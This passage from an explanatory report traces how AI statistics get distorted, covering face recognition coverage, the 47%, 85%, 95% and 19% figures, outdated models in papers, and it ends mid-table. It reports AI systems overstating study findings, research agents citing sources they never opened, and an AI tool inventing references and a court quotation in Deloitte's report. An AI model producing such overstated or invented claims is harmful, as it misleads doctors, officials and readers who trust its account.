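MIT Technology Review made the opposite mistake when it opened its story by saying that almost 200 algorithms had performed worse on nonwhite faces. NIST had tested 189 algorithms and found differences in most of them, but the magazine reported the total tested as the number that performed worse. Its sentence also doesn't account for the Chinese algorithms that did well on East Asian faces, or for the low false negative rates for Black people in mugshots.

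Privacy SOS called the results "dismal" and a best-case scenario, arguing that the poor-quality surveillance images police also search with would worsen the disparities. That is a reasonable suspicion, since false negatives did rise with the lower-quality border photographs, but it is still a prediction. NIST used no surveillance footage and did not measure how images that poor affect false positives.

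Before NIST's report, critics often made a more basic error, citing two studies of a different task as evidence against face recognition. The software in those studies guessed whether a face was male or female and did not try to identify anyone. It performed badly on Black women, including an error rate of nearly 35%. Grother and colleagues and Parker both rightly object to this use of the studies.

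On the main question, the half of the report that critics cited was more representative, because NIST's principal finding was large differences in false positives, and the algorithms without them were exceptions. But a customer buys one algorithm, which may be one of the exceptions. Grother and colleagues declined to average across algorithms, comparing it to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami, and warned that statements about face recognition as a whole "will not always be correct". Even a short account can make clear that algorithms differ. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019), published on a library news site, repeats NIST's own summary. According to the summary, false positives were higher for African American women in database searches, but not all algorithms have this problem, and the most equitable are also among the most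 accurate.

### IntelliVision and the public record

A week after announcing the Evolv case, the FTC filed a complaint against IntelliVision, whose face recognition software was used in home security systems. The company had advertised that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no gender or racial bias. The FTC compared those claims with the results of NIST's tests of the software. It alleged that IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the 100 best that NIST had tested as of December 2023, and that their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision settled, and the order requires it to support any future claim about accuracy or bias with reliable testing.

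Even if the Security Industry Association's assurance about the top 100 algorithms was correct, it didn't help IntelliVision's customers, because IntelliVision's algorithm wasn't among them. But NIST publishes results for each algorithm it tests, so customers or anyone else could have checked IntelliVision's claims without a confidentiality agreement or a leaked report. Evolv's score for detecting knives, by contrast, became public only because a university sent out the wrong file.

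## How statistics stay in use after they are corrected or out of date

People may keep repeating the wrong version of a statistic for years, even when the full report and its corrections are public. A neurologist traced in unusual detail how this happened to one claim in medicine, and four well-known statistics about AI have similar histories.

### How a weak claim gained authority

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) follows a single claim through the medical literature. The claim is that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of people with a disease called inclusion body myositis. Greenberg searched 766 papers, found 242 that discussed the claim, and recorded the 675 citations used to support statements about it. A second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17%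 of the papers.

Greenberg compared four papers whose experiments supported the belief with six whose data weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the 214 citations, or about 50 each, compared with about two each for the critical papers. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients between them. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, though a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Other scientists didn't mention these data, and nobody published a rebuttal.

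Much of the remaining repetition came through review articles, which summarise existing research and contain no new experiments. Suppose ten papers cite a review, and the review cites four experiments. Those 14 citations create 40 chains that lead from a new paper through the review to an experiment, and reviews that cite other reviews multiply the chains further. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations of the amyloid claim grew sevenfold, to 636, while chains of supportive citations grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 chains. A single review was part of 63% of all the chains in the network. The figure of 220,553 therefore measures repetition, and quoting it as an amount of evidence would be the mistake Greenberg described.

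Some writers also changed the meaning of the findings they cited. One experiment had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. In another case, scientists had suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited them but stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations for this claim about timing, nine were to papers that contained nothing on the subject. Fahnestock found that hedges like "may" were lost when a popular magazine reported on journal research, but here specialists dropped them when writing for other specialists.

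Greenberg suspects an information cascade, in which people accept the prevailing view over what they know themselves because they see an advantage in doing so. Many of the scientists may never have heard of the papers critical of the claim, because no review mentioned them. A strong hypothesis with published support also helps to win grants. Greenberg obtained nine funded proposals that relied on the claim, and eight contained selective citation or invented facts.

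Greenberg tested whether selective citation alone could explain the claim's standing by altering a copy of the network so that every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical data available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked as authorities under a method like those used by search engines. This simulation can't show what the scientists would have believed if they had read those papers. Greenberg also studied only one belief and did not test whether it was true.

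Later studies suggest that the amyloid case was extreme. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* reports that, in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, papers that found harm to human health were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that did not. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes an analysis of lung surgery for patients with bowel cancer that came closer to Greenberg's pattern. An article that questioned the operation was cited only twice. Criticism may not help much once a claim is established. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* lists misconceptions that have lasted for decades in academic writing, including learning styles and the Hawthorne effect, and argues that later citations tend to affirm such claims even after critics have attacked them.

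### 47% of jobs

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that about 47% of US employment was at risk from computers. Working with a group of machine learning researchers, they first labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, based on whether the best computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all of an occupation's tasks, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model on how those labels related to nine features of a job, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. The 47% is the share of US workers in occupations with a probability above 70%, which Frey and Osborne called high risk.

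Frey and Osborne's 47% is an estimate of what was technically possible, not the chance that a given worker will lose a job or the share of jobs that will disappear. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". That number would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance, among other things. The summary of the paper on their Oxford institute's website gives the 47% in a sentence without this qualification.

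Five years later, Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, complained that people had often taken the estimate to imply an "employment apocalypse", when it "wasn't even a prediction", and said they had given no timeline. But the original paper described the high-risk jobs as potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". It also said readers could treat the probability scale as a rough timeline, and called most workers in transport and logistics "likely to be substituted by computer capital". Readers who took the 47% as a forecast missed an explicit warning, but these passages supported their reading.

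By then other researchers had produced much lower figures. A group at the University of Mannheim put the share of exposed jobs at 9%, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put it at 14%. Both used data on individual workers, so two people with the same job title could face different risks. But the OECD also found that another 32% of jobs had a risk between 50% and 70%. With the line for high risk at 50% instead of 70%, its headline figure would have been 46%, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's 47%. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies comes from how many jobs fell just below the line in each model.

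Osborne and Frey defend their higher figure of 47% on the grounds that their model was better than the OECD's at predicting the labels of occupations hidden from it during training. That is a good reason to prefer it as a model of the experts' opinions, but it is weaker evidence about the labour market, because the labels were judgements about what machines could do. They also mention that their model rated waiters as automatable, although the experts disagreed, and that a restaurant without waiters opened in 2016. The restaurant shows that the technology exists, which is all the 47% was meant to measure, but it doesn't show how many waiters will be replaced.

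### 85% of projects

The claim that 85% of AI projects fail is usually attributed to Gartner, an American technology advisory firm. The likely source is a February 2018 press release in which Gartner (2018) predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes due to bias in data, algorithms or the teams" managing them. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*, part of a technical book, tentatively traces "numerous articles" about failing projects to that prediction.

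The popular version presents a forecast as a finding, drops the end date and replaces "erroneous outcomes" with "failure". Erroneous outcomes and failure are different things. A recruitment program that wrongly rejects some applicants because of biased data delivers erroneous outcomes, but the employer may still consider it a success. A project that runs out of money before anyone uses it has failed without delivering any outcome.

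Even in its original wording, the 85% figure isn't a measurement, because the press release describes no sample or method. It also doesn't specify how many errors a project must have to be counted, and 85% might be too low if one biased result is enough.

Even people who object to a pessimistic reading of the 85 percent figure tend to accept the figure itself. Sharma, in *85 Percent of Data & AI Projects Fail!*, writes that "Gartner loves to headline it" and argues that a high failure rate is healthy because companies run pilots to drop bad ideas early. This is a sensible view of pilots, but Gartner's forecast was about biased results, not abandoned pilots.

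Gartner has since published several figures on how AI projects turn out, and none of them updates the 85%.

| Published | What the figure describes | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | AI projects that would deliver erroneous outcomes through 2022 | 85% | None given |
| September 2018 | Digital commerce organisations that called their AI projects very or extremely successful | About 70% | Survey of 307 organisations |
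| August 2022 | AI projects that go from pilot to production | 54% on average | Survey of executives |
| April 2026 | AI uses in IT infrastructure and operations that fully succeed | 28% | Survey of 782 leaders |

In the second row, the unit changes from organisations to projects. The text of the release (Gartner, 2018) gives the share of organisations that were pleased with their projects, but the headline says that 70% of projects "are successful". The survey counts each organisation once, whether it has one project or ten.

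Gartner (2022) reported the 54% figure in the last year of the forecast. A system can go into production and still give biased results, so this figure does not show that the 85% forecast was wrong.

In the latest survey, Gartner (2026) found that 28% of these uses fully succeeded and met expectations for financial return, 20% failed outright, and 52% fell in between. A sceptic could write that 72% fall short, and a vendor that 80% don't fail. In the same survey, 77% of the leaders had at least one success. Each figure is accurate, but a reader who saw only one would get a badly incomplete picture.

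### 95% of pilots

In July 2025, four people connected with NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on networks of AI agents, completed a report on AI in business. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, collected 153 survey answers from senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They labelled their findings "preliminary". Their main chart gives the share of organisations that reached each stage with two kinds of tool:

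| Kind of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

A custom tool counted as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. The researchers relied on interviews rather than company accounts, and called the figures "directionally accurate".

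According to the chart, 80% of organisations had never piloted a custom tool. Of the 20% that had, a quarter succeeded, which is 5% of all organisations. Challapally and colleagues subtracted that 5% from 100% and called the result a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions", which counts organisations that never tried a custom tool as failures. For chatbots, they instead divided successes by pilots and got a success rate of about 83%. Measured the same way, chatbots succeeded in 40% of all organisations and custom tools in 5%, or in roughly 80% and 25% of the organisations that piloted them. Custom tools did worse on both measures, but chatbots' success rate was eight times as high on the first and only about three times as high on the second.

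The report also uses the 5% figure at different points for the share of pilots that earn millions, the share of custom tools that reach production and the share of large companies that have integrated AI into their work at scale. The executive summary goes further and says that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return", although the same page reports that nearly 40% had deployed general tools and that these mainly improved individual productivity.

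In *MIT report*, published in Fortune on 18 August, Estrada (2025) wrote that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The mistake about pilots was therefore already in the source, and Estrada's article also misreported the sample as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Another Fortune article gave the correct figures, 52 and 153, the next day (Fortune, 2025), but the first article still gave the larger numbers in May 2026.

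Estrada's article also reports that tools bought from specialist vendors succeed about 67% of the time and that tools built in-house succeed a third as often, or about 22%. No mixture of those two rates can produce an overall success rate of 5%, so a careful reader could have noticed that the percentages can't all describe the same thing.

The podcaster Rob Wiblin published the most thorough criticism six months later. Wiblin (2026) says the headline contributed to a fall in the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American stock index, though investors had other worries about AI and nobody can say how much of the fall it caused. He also points out that the projects used models from 2024, and that all four authors were developing or selling agent systems of the kind the report recommends. The 95% figure became a favourite of people who think AI is overhyped, but the report used it to argue for buying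 a different kind of AI.

Wiblin argues that the 5% probably came from two or three of the 52 organisations. If it was three, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson) is about 2% to 16%. The corrected figure, that a quarter of pilots succeed, is no more certain. About ten organisations (20% of the 52) ran pilots, and three successes in ten gives an interval of roughly 11% to 60%. "A quarter of pilots succeed" is a better reading of the chart than "95% fail", but it would be a mistake to present it as the true success rate of custom AI.

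The criticism also contains some errors. Wiblin says that a quarter of custom applications "rapidly turn a profit", but the report's definition also includes applications that raised productivity without making a profit, and the note beneath the chart gives no deadline. Wiblin's written summary says that over 90% of staff at the surveyed companies regularly used tools like ChatGPT. In the text of the report, 90% is the share of companies where workers reported such use, though a label on one of its charts has the same error. Wiblin also says the report was not publicly available when the story spread. That may have been true on the first day, but Ramel (2025) told readers on 19 August that they could find it on GitHub, a public site for sharing files and code.

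The number has stayed in use despite all this. CoderLegion's *The 95% Enterprise AI Failure Stat Is Wrong* (2026) describes how Tom Zehren, head of the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, attacked it in a talk in Las Vegas because people in the industry were still citing it in presentations and board meetings. He explained its persistence by saying that information spreads more easily as it gets shorter and older. He also called the report the number came from an "eight-page marketing memo", though it is well over eight pages long.

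### 19% slower

METR's best-known figure on programmers, published in July 2025, was sound at the time. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

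The interval only just excludes zero, and the slowdown could have been trivial or severe. METR warned that its developers and projects might not be typical, that the result did not show that AI failed to speed up most programmers, and that later models might do better. The paper's title specifies "Early-2025 AI". Sceptics still used the result as evidence that AI coding tools don't work. The claim that "AI makes programmers 19% slower" leaves out who the programmers were, how well they knew the code and which models they used.

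By early 2026, METR had new data suggesting that more recent models speed developers up materially (*Progress Report*, 2026). But it could not replace the 19% figure with an equally neat number, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part in the follow-up study, and others held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up.

A developer might have ten tasks, five that AI would let them finish in half the time and five on which it would make no difference. If the developer withholds the first five, the trial will measure no time savings. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data show. Many developers had also started running AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer measured how much work they got done.

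METR now calls this trial design unreliable, which could easily be misreported as a retraction. The problems it describes arose in the follow-up, after AI had become much more useful, and don't undermine the finding about early 2025. The old result is also still good evidence that developers can be wrong about whether AI is helping them, which is another reason to be cautious about the Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. But the 19% slowdown is out of date as of December 2026, when AI probably speeds programmers up.

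Writers who want a number will still find the 19% figure more convenient than METR's newer finding, which is essentially that there is a speedup but METR can't measure its size.

### Old models in new papers

A result can also be out of date before it is published, if researchers test an old model and draw conclusions about AI in general. To find out how common this is, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched a database for academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026. It found 112,303 that mentioned language models, and kept 18,574 that tested named models on tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. For the 12,668 papers where this was possible, it compared the best model tested with the best model available when the researchers ran the test, using the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

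The best model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the leading models, or about ten months of progress at their rate of about 12.5 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about 4 points with each year of publication. About 8% of the papers from 2025 and early 2026 had tested nothing better than GPT-3.5, a model from 2022.

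The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that tests in the rest were run 180 days before publication. If the true delay was a year, the median gap falls to 3.83 points, and with no delay it rises to 14.84. For the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. That figure may not be typical, since papers in medicine were far more likely to give a date than papers on coding.

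Many papers identified the model they tested only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5. When they guessed the version from the date instead, the median gap fell from 10.45 points to 9.01. Quoting only the 10.45 makes the gap look more precisely measured than it is.

The wording of the papers may mislead readers more than the age of the models. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than about the models tested. The odds of such a claim rose about 23% with each year of publication. A reasoning mode can greatly affect a model's performance, but among papers that tested a model with one, only 2.2% reported in the abstract whether it was on, and 21.2% did so in the full text.

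Gringras and Salahshoor give a hypothetical example of where this leads. A team tests GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, without a reasoning mode, tools or web search, and writes in its abstract that language models "fail at clinical diagnosis". A newspaper repeats the abstract's claim almost unchanged, reporting that AI fails at diagnosis, and a doctor who reads the headline reasonably believes it.

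Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to use more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but found no significant difference. Even so, negative conclusions are more likely to become false over time. If an old model could pass an exam, newer ones probably can too, but a finding that AI can't pass it may be false by the time the paper comes out. The literature will therefore tend to understate what current AI can do, even when both kinds of paper test equally old models.

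The study has limits beyond the missing dates. An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read and classified the papers, and two people checked its judgements against a sample of 231. The two disagreed enough that the share of abstracts with general claims would be 50.2% by one coder's standards and 58.6% by the other's. Conclusions about AI that rest on a dozen leading models are also counted the same as those that rest on a single weak model, though the first kind is much easier to defend. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they can't say how many of the conclusions would change. They also did not trace how any paper was used in news stories or policy documents.

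The paper's subtitle is *A Bibliometric Audit of Capability Misrepresentation in Academic AI Evaluation*. A first-page footnote explains that "misrepresentation" refers to a broad pattern and doesn't imply that any researcher acted in bad faith. People who cite the paper will copy the subtitle, usually without the footnote.

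## Errors added by AI-written summaries and unchecked references

Researchers, reporters and students increasingly ask language models to summarise studies, which adds another step where findings can change. In one clinical trial of young people with type 2 diabetes, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks but had no effect on body mass index. A summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and changed the past tense to the present. It also added the word "safe", which wasn't in the trial's conclusion.

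### Why summaries come out broader than the study

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) quotes the dulaglutide summary as an example of a "generic", a present-tense statement about a whole category with no number or "some" attached, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". A language model chooses words that are likely to come next, given the text it learned from. Scientists often write generics, even about small or unusual samples, so a model may simply be reproducing that pattern. Developers also adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers, and Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that raters prefer confident answers to hedged ones. They didn't test either explanation.

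A later survey, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), gives the idea some support. It asked people and two models how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Among the people, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the same sentence without "This study suggests that". ChatGPT-5 chose the unhedged version 52% of the time, and one of its answers included the warning that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek, like the people, mostly chose "suggests". The survey also found that laypeople took general claims to apply more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, so the readers who most need a summary are also the most likely to read it too broadly.

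Some of the papers may also contain fewer hedges than earlier ones did. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models spread. The drop is consistent with researchers using AI to write, but doesn't prove that they did.

### How often ten models overgeneralized

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. The originals came from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. Coders marked a text as general if it stated any result generically, in the present tense or as advice. They counted an overgeneralization when the summary contained such a result and the original didn't.

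The table gives the number of overgeneralized summaries of 100 medical abstracts. The second request told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Twenty of the abstracts were already general, so a model could broaden only the other 80. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of them when given a simple request.

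Asking for accuracy made general claims more likely for every model except Claude. Across the models, the odds rose by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, as a guess, that the request works like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. Another possibility is that the request produced longer summaries, which had more chances to include the one general claim needed for a text to count. Making the models' output less random worked better. At the least random setting, the odds of a general claim were 76% lower than at a typical setting.

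The paper's abstract understates how often three models overgeneralized when asked for accuracy. It gives a range of 26% to 73% of cases "even when explicitly prompted for accuracy", but the 26% is DeepSeek's net increase with the simple request. With the accuracy request, the range for those three models was 60% to 73%.

The abstract also says that newer models tended to do worse. That was true of the LLaMA models, and Claude's figures rose too, though they never differed significantly from the originals. The results for OpenAI's models were mixed. On a simple request, the number of medical texts with a general claim rose by 30 with GPT-4 Turbo and 45 with ChatGPT-4o, but by only 21 with the newer ChatGPT-4.5.

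How much these findings matter depends on the definition of "overgeneralization". In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch calls Peters and Chin-Yee's study careful but advises some skepticism about its conclusions, first because it gives the term a very specific meaning. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were true. They counted one summary because it reported that caffeinated coffee "does not" significantly increase a type of irregular heartbeat, where the abstract had "did not". Few readers would be misled by that change, but a doctor might act on the dulaglutide summary.

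### "Nearly five times more likely"

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the 100 full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The human summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the human ones to contain broad generalizations, according to the paper's abstract.

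That figure is an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70), so it can be misread in the same way as the odds ratios for press releases. For example, if 40% of the human summaries had contained a general claim, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76% of the AI summaries did, which is less than twice the share. The human summaries were written by specialists for other specialists, not by university press officers, who often exaggerate.

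Other writers then stretched the results further:

- Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, from Peters's own employer, says that the models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study measured broader conclusions, not inaccurate ones, and the 73% belongs to one model with one request.
- Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* says that ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times as likely as human experts to oversimplify, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. The comparison with humans used 600 AI summaries, and none of them came from Llama.

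Nothing suggests that a language model wrote either of these. People applied the findings of a study on overgeneralization too broadly, and the press again followed a source that had already overstated its result.

### Whether 2026 models do better

Nobody seems to have repeated the test on 2026 models, so we can't say whether these rates have fallen. The closest study, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), examines a harder task, in which AI systems search for sources and write a long report with citations. The study extracted the main conclusions from such reports. One AI agent then searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted each conclusion. A third model scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, with 3 or more meaning materially overstated.

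On the largest of four sets of questions, this happened with about 27% of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, just over half of those from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% of those from Gemini Deep Research. These shares are rough, because a person who rescored a sample agreed with only 62% of the scoring model's decisions to mark a claim as materially overstated. But the problem clearly hasn't gone away. Singha Roy and colleagues also repeat the "nearly five times more likely" figure from Peters and Chin-Yee.

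The study suggests that one easily fixed cause is that models don't open most of the documents they cite. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of them and GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19%. For the rest, both models relied on short extracts in the search results, so they could miss caveats in the full text. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5 and from 29% to 12% for Luna. Neither change alone achieved nearly as much. The earlier finding that asking for accuracy backfires came from a different task with different instructions, so the two results don't conflict.

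Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports that experts preferred summaries by OpenScholar, a system researchers built for literature reviews, to those by PhD students and postdocs. This suggests the system is useful, but if people prefer confident writing, a preference test could favour summaries that overgeneralize.

### AI assistants and the news

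AI assistants also summarise journalism. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested how well they do it. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the AI assistants' answers. The most common was sourcing (31%), which includes giving no source or citing one that doesn't support the claim. Accuracy came next (20%), then missing context (14%). Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. The other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37% and averaged about 34%, so Gemini raised the overall figure by about 11 percentage points.

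The results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 48% of the answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. And the broadcasters aren't neutral, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but an independent replication would be useful.

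The EBU's web page for the study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), states that AI "routinely misrepresents news content". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's headline, *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds*, makes a stronger claim. "Nearly half" refers to the study's 45% figure, which can include entirely correct answers that have no source. The figure for inaccurate answers is 20%.

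The 45% figure is probably also out of date. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between its first round, published in February 2025, and this one. The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but no second international round seems to have appeared. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure, though it gave the study's date.

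Other groups ran different tests in 2026, with mixed results. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested how chatbots and search engines handled false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement.

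*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a series of reports by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact on its own benchmark. Disrupts' article about the work, *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, discloses that an AI assistant drafted it from the announcement and an editor checked it. Its headline generalizes from a ten-week test of five models to "AI chatbots", as many human headline writers would have done.

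### A digest of the wrong graph

Unlike the summaries discussed so far, Ainauten's *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* doesn't describe the right study. This short, apparently machine-written digest has the title of MIT Technology Review's article about METR's time-horizon graph but describes a graph that doesn't exist. SmarterX's *AI Just Crossed a Major Threshold for Autonomous Work (And It's Accelerating)*, which was written by a human, correctly describes METR's graph as a rising line measured in minutes of human work.

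| What the digest claims | What METR's graph contains |
|---|---|
| It is a bar chart | A trend line through models released over several years |
| It counts the "autonomous replication and hacking tasks" a model solves | The human working time of tasks that a model completes, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| It gives no context on success rate | A 50% success rate is part of the definition |
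| A bar might stand "at 60%" | Results are lengths of time, such as 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| METR tests models "before they ship" | The first version went back six years, so many of the models had long been public |
| People misread it as proof that a model is safe or dangerous | METR's corrections mostly concern jobs, reliability and how long an agent can run |

A few details are right. METR grew out of ARC Evals, some of its tasks involve hacking, and the graph doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Those details may explain the mistake, since a language model with little more than the headline and METR's name could have filled in the rest from articles about older tests, such as the one on GPT-4. That is speculation, and a hurried person could have made the same error.

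A newcomer would find it hard to tell that the digest is wrong, because it sounds sensible and even includes the complaint that "nobody reads the footnotes". The usual advice to look for missing caveats wouldn't help, since the digest has plenty of caveats, but they are about the wrong graph. A glance at the original would have revealed the mistake.

SmarterX's article never mentions the 50% success rate. It also quotes the company's founder as saying that the horizon doubles about every six months, although the article itself gives a doubling time of 89 days.

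### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The report, published on 4 July 2025, cost about A$440,000. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that it contained references to academic work that didn't exist and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Some of the invented works were attributed to professors at Lund University and the University of Sydney, according to Malay Mail (2025).

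Neither Deloitte nor DEWR caught the errors before publication. Newsday (2025) credits Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, with flagging them. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* dates the first public complaints to August. After a journalist's enquiry, DEWR called the allegations serious and wanted an answer from Deloitte the same day. In a further email, it told the firm to check every reference and asked for a personal assurance that the corrected report would be verified.

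The new version, which appeared in early October, omitted more than a dozen of the false references and footnotes. It also disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to BusinessNow, whose story dates the contract a year too early. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department in a letter of 14 October. CFO Dive puts the refund at just over A$97,000, about 22% of the fee.

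Deloitte maintained that the substance of the review still stood. That may be true, but if the firm could delete the references without changing the substance, the references had never supported it and had given readers a false impression of how much evidence there was.

Looking up each title would have quickly exposed the invented papers, but an outsider found them first, which suggests that nobody had done so. Other respected institutions have made similar mistakes, including the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which admitted in April 2026 that AI had put errors into a court filing. These cases don't show how common false references are, because we hear about them only when somebody checks, and nobody has counted how many consultancy reports contain them.

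In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references in scientific papers to real publications. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors and gaps in the databases, so they counted only the increase since language models became common. They estimated that by August 2025, 0.27% of references in peer-reviewed biomedical papers were invented, as were 1.91% in a large collection of social science working papers. Their headline figure of 146,932 invented references in 2025 is less certain than it looks, because it assumes that the trend continued after August.

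Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, so a spot check could easily miss them. When biology preprints with unmatched references later appeared in journals, about 85% of the invented references were still there. Zhao and colleagues expect government and corporate reports to be worse because they get less scrutiny. That seems likely, but their data can't confirm it.

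They also think that citing a real paper for something it doesn't say is a more common error. Scientists did this with the amyloid claim long before language models existed. A program that looks up titles would have caught Deloitte's invented papers, but it would pass a real reference to the dulaglutide trial beside the claim that the drug is "effective and safe". Somebody has to open the paper and compare what it says with the claim to catch that error.

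## What keeps caveats attached: experiments, reporting standards and law

Most of the errors described so far were found after publication, when somebody compared two public texts. Press officers can act earlier by wording the first announcement more carefully, evaluators by agreeing on what a test report has to contain, and lawmakers by punishing misleading claims. Researchers have tested careful wording far more thoroughly than standards or laws, but only on health news and official statistics.

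### A randomised trial of press releases

Sumner and colleagues could not tell whether exaggerated press releases cause exaggerated news, because they had only observed the two together. Members of the same group later ran a trial. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, describe how nine British press offices sent them health-related releases just before issuing them. The team randomly assigned 312 releases to four groups:

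| Group | Releases | What the researchers suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 89 | An irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage" |
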